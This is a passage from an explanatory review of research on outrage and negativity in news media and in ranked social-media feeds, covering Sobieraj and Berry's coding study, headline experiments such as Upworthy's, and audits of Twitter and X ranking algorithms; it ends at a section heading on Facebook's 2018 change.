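The most direct measurement of outrage comes from Sobieraj and Berry's *From Incivility to Outrage* (2011), which examined US cable television, talk radio, political blogs and newspaper columns over ten weeks in the spring of 2009. Tufts Now's *Left is Mean but Right is Meaner* (2011) describes "outrage talk" as political speech meant to provoke anger, righteousness, fear or moral indignation through tactics such as exaggeration, personal attacks and misleading or partial claims about opponents.

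Four researchers coded each programme, blog post or column for thirteen variables, including insulting language, name-calling and exaggeration that misrepresents an opponent. They also judged the overall tone of each item and how much of it was outrage. At least one instance of outrage appeared in every television episode, 98.8% of radio programmes and 82.8% of blog posts. Some programmes had more than one instance a minute.

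Items from the right averaged 15.57 instances and those from the left 10.32, although both sides used much the same tactics. An item could be a whole broadcast or a single blog post, so if one side's sample contained more long broadcasts, its average would be higher for that reason alone.

Sobieraj and Berry had expected the newspaper columns to be milder and were surprised by how much outrage they found. To see whether this was new, they coded columns by ten widely syndicated writers from ten-week periods in 1955 and 1975. Outrage was almost absent in both years, even though the 1975 sample came just after Watergate and at the end of the Vietnam War. In 2009 the average column contained nearly six instances, or about one every 125 words in a 750-word column.

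In the spring of 2009, Twitter was years away from ranking its feed, and Facebook had not yet begun choosing popular stories by counting likes and comments. So engagement-based ranking can't have caused the difference between the columns of 1975 and those of 2009. If the measurement is right, outrage increased greatly before such ranking began.

The study covers opinion, so it can't show that ordinary news reports became more outraged. It also has no earlier figures for cable, radio or blogs, so only the columns provide evidence of change.

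The definition does not match moral outrage exactly. It could include mockery of a senator's haircut, even if the writer isn't angry about any wrong, and it might exclude a column that condemned a massacre in plain, accurate language. Because the measure is partly one of style, some of the increase could come from writers who were ruder than their predecessors but no angrier.

The most syndicated columnists of 1955 may also have been among the most restrained, because they had to be acceptable to many different editors. Angrier writers could have been working for smaller papers. Coders in the twenty-first century may also miss insults that readers in 1955 would have recognised. These problems could account for some of the difference, but probably not for a rise from almost no instances to six per column.

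Party invective had faded from American newspapers by the 1950s, so the results show a rise from an unusually calm period, though not necessarily to a record high.

Sobieraj and Berry attribute the rise in outrage to a more polarized public and to intense competition for audiences and advertisers. As an example, Berry told Tufts Now (2013) that Fox's cable news ratings rose after Barack Obama's election in 2008. "They had a better product to sell," he said, because they could tell viewers who was ruining America. This is a sensible explanation of why outrage might be profitable, but their study doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare columnists or hosts who faced more competition with others who faced less.

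### Other possible causes

Light cameras and digital editing arrived in the same years as new competitors, and made it easier to shoot in the street and add effects. Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues accept that this technology may explain some of the change in Dutch television, but doubt that it explains the greater use of personal stories and members of the public. Small cameras also make it easier to film people at home, so the distinction is less sharp than the researchers suggest.

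The comparison between countries is better evidence on this point. By 2007, broadcasters throughout Western Europe could buy much the same equipment, yet those in more fragmented markets used more music and visual effects. Production technology is an even weaker explanation for the newspaper columns, since columnists don't need new equipment to insult people. Technology could still have affected columnists indirectly, by making possible the cable channels and blogs that competed with them for attention.

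Funding clearly affects television news, but profit alone doesn't explain why publishers print sensational stories. Meiseberg, Lengers and Ehrmann (2016), in *The Economics of Sensationalism*, studied coverage of what they call the most spectacular German scandal in recent decades and found that neither news companies nor advertisers benefited from it. They blame the coverage on journalists pursuing their own interests. One scandal can't settle the question, and a paper that ignored a story all its rivals were running might have lost readers. In that case, each paper would have had to cover the scandal to protect its sales, even though none gained.

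Regulation is the hardest cause to separate from competition, because governments decide how many broadcasters there are. A licensing freeze meant that newspapers in some American towns faced television in 1949 and others only in 1953, and commercial channels spread across Western Europe after governments liberalized broadcasting. In both cases, the change in the rules worked by letting in competitors.

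The best-known American rule on what broadcasters say was the Fairness Doctrine, which required them to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views until the Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987. A one-sided talk show would have been risky for a station under that rule, so the end of the doctrine may well have helped outrage spread on the radio. But the doctrine never applied to newspapers, and newspaper columns are the only medium in which Sobieraj and Berry measured an increase. Its end could have affected columnists only indirectly, for example if they began to imitate successful radio hosts. Coding early-1980s talk radio for the same thirteen variables would show whether hosts were calmer while the rule was in force.

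## Tests of what readers choose

Dutch television news became more sensational as channels multiplied, but that doesn't show that viewers wanted it to. Broadcasters may have misjudged their audiences or copied each other. Researchers can study what audiences choose by fixing what is on offer and recording how people respond. They have done this with finger sensors, mock news pages and randomised headline tests on live websites. Most of this research measures negativity, and only a little measures anger or hostility toward other groups.

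### Bodily reactions to bad news

Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir showed seven BBC World News stories, in random order, to 1,156 people in 17 countries. Sensors on participants' fingers recorded their pulse and their skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. On average, participants reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones by both measures, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*.

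Individuals varied widely around the average, and in some countries the difference between responses to negative and positive stories wasn't statistically significant. With about 68 people per country, the study could easily have missed a real effect in any one of them. MinnPost's *Worldwide humans are more responsive to negative news study suggests* (2019) adds that everyone watched British reports, with captions for people who didn't speak English, so viewers might have reacted differently to their own country's news. The researchers concluded that positive news has a larger audience than journalists tend to assume.

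Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated part of the experiment with 97 people in the Netherlands. They used four of the original clips: a fire in a Peruvian town, food shortages in Niger, zoo gorillas returning to the wild, and an 11-year-old film-maker. Skin conductance again rose more during the negative clips, but the effect was less than half the size of the original and not statistically significant. The two effects also didn't differ significantly, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the first study.

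A strong bodily reaction to a news clip doesn't show that someone would choose to watch it. Skin conductance measures the intensity of a feeling, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so Dubèl and colleagues also recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. It was more active during the negative clips, and participants said those clips made them feel worse. Yet they reported feeling more aroused by the positive clips. Someone who sweats and frowns at a report on hunger might watch to the end or change the channel, and these experiments can't show which, because participants watched whatever the researchers put in front of them.

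### What people say and what they open

*Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka, 2013) describes an experiment on which political news stories people choose to read. The researchers told about 100 students at McGill University in Montreal that the study would track their eye movements while they watched television news. The students first had to browse a page of 30 headlines about Canadian politics and read whatever interested them, supposedly to calibrate the equipment. There was no eye tracker, and the researchers only wanted to know which stories the students opened. They hoped that students who thought nobody was watching their choices would choose naturally.

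Trussler and Soroka conclude that people prefer negative news whatever they say in surveys, but their data support this only weakly. They report that students opened 10.5% of the negative stories they saw, 9.1% of the neutral ones and 8.5% of the positive ones. But the counts in the same table (141 of 1,483, 66 of 601 and 108 of 1,275) give 9.5%, 11.0% and 8.5%, which puts neutral stories first. Without one popular headline, "Canada's promise needs to be kept", neutral stories tie with negative ones. After adjusting for a story's position on the page and its type, the researchers estimated that the odds of opening a clearly positive story were about a quarter lower than for a clearly negative one. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

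Tone made no difference to which policy articles students opened, but when articles treated politics as a contest, students were nearly twice as likely to open a negative story as a positive one. Canadian students opened negative stories roughly 50% more often than positive ones, while foreign students showed no preference. This difference between the groups is also significant only at the 10% level. Trussler and Soroka suggest that people with a stake in a country's politics find bad news about it more informative. They reason that if people read bad news purely for entertainment, it should have appealed to the foreign students too.

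Afterwards the students said whether they thought the media were too negative and cynical about politicians. Their answers didn't predict which stories they had opened. Stated preferences may be a poor guide to behaviour, or the test may have missed a moderate relationship because each student had opened only about three stories. The survey question was also about the tone of coverage rather than what students wanted to read. A student could dislike cynical coverage in general and still want to read about an alleged scheme to stop people voting, which was the subject of one of the negative headlines.

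The gap between what people say and what they do is relevant to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users consume things they later regret. The McGill experiment doesn't test regret, because the researchers never asked students whether they were glad to have read a story.

### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, presented itself as a source of positive news and promoted its stories through social media. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They then tested the most promising ones by showing them to visitors at random and counting clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained data from 22,743 of these tests for *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). Their main results come from the 12,448 tests that remained after filtering, which covered 53,699 headlines.

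Each test compared headlines for the same story, so differences in clicks came from the presentation rather than the event. For one story about cannabis, click rates ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%. The most-clicked headline was a joke about the numbers 4 and 20, ahead of one saying that the speaker's views would "Make Both Sides Angry".

Across all the tests, each additional negative word in a headline of about 15 words raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, or 13.9 clicks per thousand views. One more negative word raised that to about 14.2 clicks per thousand, which is one extra click for roughly every 3,100 views.

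An editor couldn't have seen an effect this small in a single test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting it would take about two million views of each headline, and the average headline got about 3,800. Robertson and colleagues could measure it only by pooling thousands of tests. Rozado and colleagues suggest that publishers learned from headline testing to write negative headlines. If other sites' readers were like Upworthy's, editors at those sites would have needed to notice a pattern across a very large number of tests to learn this. In any one test, the joke or the turn of phrase would usually have mattered more than the tone.

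Upworthy's headlines didn't become overwhelmingly negative either. Positive words made up 2.83% of the words in the headlines it tested, and negative words 2.62%. Its editors may have been protecting the site's reputation for good news, or they may not have noticed that bad news had a small advantage.

Upworthy randomised whole headlines, and a headline with a negative word usually differs from its rivals in other ways too. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity and got similar results with other word lists, so the pattern is probably real. But Upworthy's negative headlines may also have been more specific or given away less of the story, and readers may have been partly responding to that.

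### Anger, fear and sadness

Robertson and colleagues expected words expressing anger, fear or sadness to attract clicks, but only those expressing sadness did. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when the proportion of each kind of word rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically vary.

| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| All negative words | +1.5% |
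| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

The anger result is inconclusive, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect. Moral words reduced clicks by more than negative words increased them. Negative words also increased clicks less in headlines that contained moral words. These results don't suggest that Upworthy's readers were especially drawn to moral outrage.

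However, in an exploratory analysis, Robertson and colleagues combined their scores for basic emotions into 24 more complex ones and found that headlines scoring high on "outrage" got more clicks. With 24 combinations, some would probably have seemed to matter by chance. Scores built from word lists also don't measure whether a headline accuses anyone. There is stronger evidence that these readers preferred sad headlines, which need not blame anyone, as in "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer."

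Upworthy's tests show a small preference for negativity but no clear preference for outrage. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share with others than when they click in private.

### Negative headlines about out-groups

The results differ when headlines mention social groups. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the same Upworthy archive. They compared headlines that contained negative language, language about group identity, both or neither. They also separated negativity about readers' own groups from negativity about other groups.

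The table shows the results of both Upworthy studies as clicks per thousand views. The conversion uses the average rate of 13.9 for every result, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Headline | Change in click rate | Clicks per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Average | – | 13.9 |
| One more positive word | −1.0% | 13.8 |
| One more negative word | +2.3% | 14.2 |
| Negative language only | +4.3% | 14.5 |
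| Identity language only | +5.9% | 14.7 |
| Negative and identity language | +9.9% | 15.3 |
| Negative about the in-group | +1.6% | 14.1 |
| Negative about an out-group | +14.1% | 15.9 |

Combining negative language with identity language has an effect close to the sum of their separate effects. The target of the negativity matters much more. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* found that negative language about an out-group raised the click rate almost nine times as much as negative language about the in-group. This is the best evidence from these experiments that hostility attracts readers, and it suggests that counts of negative words that ignore the target understate the demand for hostility. Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that publishers have an incentive to disparage out-groups.

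Even so, the gain is about two clicks per thousand views. The result also depends on deciding which groups Upworthy's readers belonged to, and the archive doesn't identify individual readers. The social groups in the headlines weren't necessarily political parties. Another site's readers could have different out-groups or care less about them.

### Tests on 398 other sites

Upworthy was one unusual website, whereas *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, draws on more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms. On average, negative language made no difference to engagement. The effect varied greatly between sites, and neither the content of the stories nor the structure of the sites explained why. A small average advantage like Upworthy's could be hard to detect amid that much variation, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but Upworthy's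 2.3% can't be treated as a general rule.

The researchers then ran five experiments with 8,369 participants to look for an explanation. In some experiments, they asked people to imagine looking for either trustworthy news or something fun to read. Participants rated how likely they would be to read various headlines. One mild headline was "Congress Passes Budget in Close Vote After Intense Discussions", and its harshest version was "Congress Reeks of Chaos and Contempt as Budget Scrapes By Amid Rage".

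People who wanted credible news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and it made them less willing to read the story, even when the subject was socially important. For people who wanted enjoyment, the same language may have made a story more appealing, though the preprint presents this result tentatively. According to its longer abstract, these goals come from the audiences that different platforms attract, not from the platforms' design.

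The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that sites differ. Participants rated how likely they were to read a story, and people who have just imagined themselves as careful readers may say what they think a careful reader would. Researchers at McGill used a fake eye tracker to try to avoid this problem. The experiments also used separate participants, so the claim that differences in readers' goals caused the differences among the 398 sites is an inference.

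### When good news does better

In two other studies, readers chose positive or neutral news more often. In *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, Andersen and Shehata (2025) ran a choice experiment over time with news stories about Swedish schools, some emphasising the positive side and others the negative. They had predicted a general preference for negative stories, but participants chose the positive ones more often.

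People also tended to choose news that matched what they already believed. Those with a low opinion of Swedish schools were more likely to pick negative stories, and those with a high opinion were more likely to pick positive ones. Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed this preference in their model of newspaper competition. With this preference, demand for bad news can vary by subject, so someone who is gloomy about the economy but happy with the local school might want bad news about the economy and good news about the school.

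Both positive and negative stories led to more positive beliefs over time, so the experiment didn't show that such choices reinforce people's beliefs or make pessimists more pessimistic. Andersen and Shehata suggest that the information in the stories mattered more than their emphasis. The result may not extend to crime or politicians, because people may hold different attitudes toward them than toward schools.

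In the largest of these studies, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) analysed 6,081,134 Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain from January 2020 to April 2024. They trained software to label each post as negative or not, counting both bad events and negative wording. They estimate that about 12.6% of a typical outlet's posts were negative. These got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares. Among political posts, negative ones got 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

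This study is much broader than Upworthy's tests but is weaker evidence about what causes engagement, because nobody randomised the posts. A negative post might report a fatal fire and a positive one a cup final, so the comparison mixes tone with subject. Talaga and colleagues also had no figures for clicks or for how many people saw each post. A post could get few reactions because Facebook's ranking software showed it to few people. And many people who read about a fatal fire wouldn't think of pressing a button under it.

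The reactions are hard to interpret because the data combined "like", "love", "care", "haha", "sad" and "angry" into one total, so it is unclear whether angry reactions rose. A negative post could get many more angry reactions and still have a lower total if it got fewer likes.

Talaga and colleagues argue that their findings ease the worry that algorithms favour negative news. This seems partly right. If Facebook rewarded reactions and comments equally on every post, it would have little reason to favour these outlets' negative posts in general. But the data cover only posts by news organisations, so they don't show how people responded to negative posts by politicians, campaigners or friends. The effect also varied in size and direction between outlets, much as it did between the 398 websites, so for some outlets negative posts may well have drawn more engagement.

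### Why the results differ

The studies measured different moments in a reader's encounter with the news, from the quick decision in a headline test to the slower act of writing a comment. *The Paradox of Negative News* tracked how people behaved when shown real news in an imitation of a social media feed. Negative posts drew more engagement at first, but their lead shrank within seconds, and engagement with positive news held up better over time. That could help explain why the same person clicks on bad news and also avoids the news because it is depressing. A test of first clicks may therefore overstate how much bad news people want over a whole session.

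The studies also compared different things. Upworthy's tests compared different headlines for the same story, whereas the Facebook study compared posts about different events. Both results could be correct if readers prefer a slightly negative headline for any given story but respond more warmly to happy events than to sad ones.

Differences between audiences are probably at least as important. People choose which sites to visit, so a site's readers aren't a random sample of the public. Suppose a site publishes many gloomy headlines, and visitors who dislike them stop coming. The remaining visitors will mind gloom less, so the site's next tests will favour gloomy headlines more strongly. Its editors could conclude that the public wants bad news when they have only measured the people who stayed. This could happen on any site that tests headlines, even one without a ranked feed.

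Reader goals could also explain some older history. In the 1890s, Hearst's *Journal* sold excitement and Ochs's *New York Times* sold reliability, to different readers in the same city. If the preprint's explanation is right, a lurid headline that helped the *Journal* could have driven away some *Times* subscribers. No one ran headline tests then, so this is only a plausible reading, but it is consistent with the growth of both papers.

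Tone can matter to a publisher or a platform even if its average effect is zero. If negative headlines raised clicks by 10% on half of all sites and lowered them by 10% on the rest, publishers of the sites that gained clicks would still have a reason to write them. A ranking algorithm that predicts each user's behaviour separately could also exploit preferences that cancel out in the average.

None of these studies can show whether readers' appetite for negativity has changed. The earliest are from the 2010s, when people had already spent years with cable news, websites and social media. Trussler and Soroka acknowledge that the media probably shape demand as well as respond to it. The preferences researchers measured at Upworthy could therefore partly result from the negative news that earlier competition produced.

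## Audits of what ranked feeds select

In a headline test, an editor or researcher decides what readers can choose from, while in a ranked feed, software decides this separately for each person. But a feed also depends on whom its owner follows. Someone who follows many angry columnists, for example, will see angry posts however the software orders them, so looking at people's feeds alone doesn't show what the software adds.

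An audit collects a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, so neither the user's politics nor the day's news can explain a difference between them. Studies that ignore people's own choices can reach badly wrong conclusions. Milli and colleagues point to research in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which came after many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers there.

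### Anger and hostility on Twitter

Milli and colleagues published the final version of their February 2023 Twitter audit in 2025. The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Some took part more than once, so the audit collected 1,730 pairs of feeds. The browser extension covered the screen while it collected the ranked tweets, so participants didn't see them before the survey. On average, only two or three of the ten tweets in one feed also appeared in the other.

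Participants rated each tweet's author for anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, and rated how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also judged the author's out-group hostility, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets and which way political tweets leaned.

In the table, emotion ratings range from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Answers about wanting similar tweets count as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The final column gives the effect of ranking in standard deviations, based on how much chronological feeds varied between users.

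| What participants rated | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Author's happiness, all tweets | 1.31 | 1.33 | No clear effect |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to an out-group, share of all tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
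| Wants tweets like it, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like it, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Ranking had its largest effect on anger in political tweets. In an earlier version of the study by Milli and colleagues, 62% of political tweets in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% expressed out-group hostility, compared with 38%. Both kinds of feed contained about the same number of political tweets, but the ranker selected angrier ones.

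Ranking added about three hostile tweets per hundred across all tweets. In another Twitter audit, users viewed about 30 tweets per session. At that rate, ranking would add roughly one hostile tweet per session to the two or three already in a chronological feed. Someone who opens the app several times a day would get more than a thousand extra hostile tweets a year. But most of the hostility in these feeds was already present, before ranking, in what followed accounts posted or retweeted.

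Readers felt slightly happier after reading the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They felt worse about their political opponents too, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers for whether users come back.

Because people may see hostility in an opponent's tweet that they would excuse in an ally's, the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the same questions about the tweets. Its answers showed the same pattern. The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, but the increases in partisanship and out-group hostility appeared for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

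The anger ratings don't isolate moral outrage, and they apply to an old version of the software. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement. X's January 2026 description lists fifteen, and the company has changed how it treats replies.

### What people say they want

Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But participants in the audit said they only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The gap between what people engage with and what they say they want is therefore widest for politics, where ranking also added the most anger. One would expect this gap if people engage with political posts on impulse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

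The divergence is real but modest. The drop for political tweets is equivalent to about three in every hundred ratings changing from yes to no. Even among the political tweets that the ranker selected, yes answers outnumbered no answers by about 47 percentage points. The ranker gave participants a somewhat worse selection of political tweets than they would have got by reading the newest tweets from accounts they followed.

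The 2023 paper *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which some people received recommendations based on what they actually wanted and others based on what they ideally wanted. The paper gives the example of someone who is tempted by a sensationalized political opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. People were more likely to choose content that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

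### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues had each participant rate about twenty tweets, then built a stated-preference feed from the ten that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and out-group hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

A possible drawback of the improvement is that the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranked feed, so people who ask for less hostility may mostly want less hostility toward themselves. The new feed also did not clearly change how participants felt about either side compared with the ranked feed.

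Twitter's ranker, by contrast, raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's political opponents from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one. The share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. By this measure, the ranked feed was less of an echo chamber, even though it was angrier.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Twitter's ranker had selected about half of the twenty tweets, so few of the tweets from opponents may have been civil. A platform could choose from a far larger pool. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't increase.

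### Which accounts gained visibility

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used the same data to study which accounts benefited from ranking. The original sample leaned heavily left, so they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They then counted how many of these 376 people each account reached in each feed.

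Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, reached 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones. Other large gains went to influencers and provocateurs, many with mainly right-leaning followers. News organisations had some of the largest losses. The Associated Press's reach fell from 52 participants to 12, and that of the *New York Times* from 56 to 23.

News outlets post often, so they lose visibility under ranking partly because it removes the advantage a chronological feed gives frequent posters. Tweets in the ranked feeds also contained little more than half as many links as those in the chronological feeds, according to the supplement by Milli and colleagues, and an earlier audit with eight automated accounts had a similar result. On Twitter in 2023, ranking increased anger while making major news organisations less visible, so much of the added anger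 probably came from individual commentators. The Milli audit therefore provides little direct evidence that ranking made the news articles people saw angrier.

To find out what the successful accounts had in common, Efstratiou and colleagues examined 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. They used a language model to label each tweet as "agitating" if it stirred up conflict. Their example was a tweet saying that a politician "is trying to destroy America", which might provoke both supporters and opponents without being abusive.

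Ranking increased the visibility of accounts that posted a larger share of agitating tweets and reduced the visibility of accounts that posted more about politics. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter gained the most. On average, each reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than an otherwise similar account, or roughly four more people per thousand. Paying for a Twitter Blue subscription made no clear difference.

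These factors help explain why right-leaning accounts did well. On average, 30% of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if politics had played no part. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones.

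Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that the ranker probably rewarded these accounts' behaviour rather than their politics. That is a reasonable reading of the gains on the right, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after the same adjustment. Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the ranker was already showing them to him, in which case his replies were partly a result of their success. The data also don't show that predicted engagement alone explains his own prominence. The code that Twitter released a month later included a label for his tweets, although the researchers think it was probably there for testing and monitoring.

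The researchers checked the agitation labels against one team member's judgments of 200 tweets and found reasonable but far from complete agreement. Still, the association with agitation is consistent with the participants' own ratings of anger, which came from a different method.

### Replies and misplaced values on X

If a ranker selects political posts that some users dislike, it must be learning from something other than approval. Replies are a likely candidate, because people reply to posts to argue with them.

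Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each participant completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance, and a language model estimated which of them each post expressed. Unlike the earlier Twitter audit, the main analysis was limited to posts from accounts that participants followed. It measured which of those posts the ranker promoted into the "For You" feed, so posts by strangers couldn't account for any difference.

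The table shows how closely different sets of posts matched participants' stated values. A correlation of 1 would mean the values were in the same order, −1 would mean they were in reverse order, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the ranker | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by participants | 0.25 | 0.22 |
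| Reposted by participants | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by participants | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, but the ranker tended to promote posts that didn't match those values, especially for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and those expressed in promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The ranker promoted posts that expressed values such as obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others.

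Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could produce this mismatch through a loop:

1. A user sees a post that conflicts with their values and replies to object.
2. The ranker treats the reply as engagement and predicts that the user will reply to similar posts.
3. Predicted replies carry a heavy weight, so similar posts move up the feed.
4. The user sees more of them and objects again.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded. But in the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

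The mismatch is better established than this explanation. The researchers' data on participants' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, which suggests that people often reply to posts they agree with. Epstein and colleagues say the loop still needs a causal test.

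Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported this in his response to the study, saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he also said X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts a month earlier, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Strangers' posts would then have to compete with friends' posts that were boosted much more strongly. Bier had access to data that outsiders lack, but he was describing the success of his own company's fix, and nobody has yet repeated the 2024 audit on the new version.

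Some descriptions of the study overstate its results. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement. The study also measured values rather than outrage, and a furious post about cruelty to animals could match a reader's values.

In a related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people choose which values they wanted to see more of and then re-ranked their feeds. The new order was nearly unrelated to the engagement-based order, with an average correlation of 0.06, and the new feeds contained more posts about the welfare of others. But a correlation near zero shows only that the engagement ranking is largely unrelated to these values, which might also be true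 of a feed sorted by topic or date. The negative correlations for Democrats are stronger evidence that X's ranker worked against what users said they valued.

Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that ranking by values could create "value echo chambers". A similar problem appeared in the Twitter feed built from stated preferences.

### Negative stories in a news app

The Twitter and X audits cover feeds in which news appears alongside jokes, arguments and holiday photographs. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) studied a setting closer to a newspaper. They analysed six months of choices by roughly 25,000 users of SmartNews, an app that collects articles from publishers.

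Someone who reads mostly bad news may prefer it, or the app may be offering little else. Suppose 60% of the stories in one reader's feed are negative, and so are 60% of the stories she opens. She isn't choosing bad news over good. Suppose another reader's feed is only 25% negative, but 40% of the stories he opens are negative. He has a stronger preference for bad news than she does, even though it makes up less of his reading. Researchers who recorded only what people opened would wrongly conclude that her preference is stronger.

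Noh and Soroka found lasting differences in how strongly individuals favoured negative stories, and examined how far personalized feeds sustained those differences. Earlier surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden had similar results. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* found that some people are more drawn to negative news than others, and that part of the difference persists over time, although circumstances also matter. People's tastes for bad news therefore do seem to vary, as the earlier comparison of front pages and personalized feeds assumed.

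The SmartNews data come from ordinary use of the app, so they can't fully separate what readers preferred from what the app showed them. A reader who opened several negative stories in the first month may have received more of them in the second and become used to them. The study also concerns negativity, not out-group hostility.

### The pool, the follows and the reader

An audit measures what a ranker selects from existing posts, but it can't show why people wrote them. In the Twitter audit, 38% of political tweets in the chronological feeds expressed out-group hostility, and ranking raised this to 46%. Suppose the share would have been 20% if ranking had never existed, and that it rose to 38% because people learned that hostile tweets did well in ranked feeds. Ranking would then have added 26 percentage points, but the audit would find only eight. If the 38% instead came from older causes,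 such as partisan media and competition for attention, eight points would be about right. The audit can't distinguish between these cases because its data would be the same in both.

The ranker also has some influence on the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. Someone who finds an angry commentator through the ranked feed and follows him will then see him in the chronological feed too, which makes the two feeds look more alike. Recommendations can also broaden what people follow. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions about whom to follow ended up with more homogeneous networks than those that accepted them.

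An audit also doesn't show what a feed does to its reader over time. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel immediately after reading it, and that feeling may have faded within minutes. They also read twenty tweets closely, though they might normally have scrolled past many of them. To test whether a ranked feed changes what people believe, how they feel about opponents or what they post, researchers have to change the feeds people use, as they have done in field experiments on X and Bluesky.

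## What happened when Facebook and X changed what their feeds rewarded

An audit compares two feeds at one moment. When a platform changes what its ranking algorithm optimizes for, researchers can compare feeds before and after the change. Users have the same friends, politics and appetite for bad news the day after the change as the day before. If posts in the feed become angrier within months, a shift in readers' tastes is an unlikely explanation. But publishers and politicians can adapt within months, so the comparison includes some of their response as well as the algorithm's effect.

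Facebook changed what its feed rewarded in 2018, and X has published enough of its ranking weights since 2023 to show that it made a change too. Both companies already ranked posts by engagement, so these cases are evidence about the effects of rewarding one kind of engagement instead of another.

### Facebook's points for interaction

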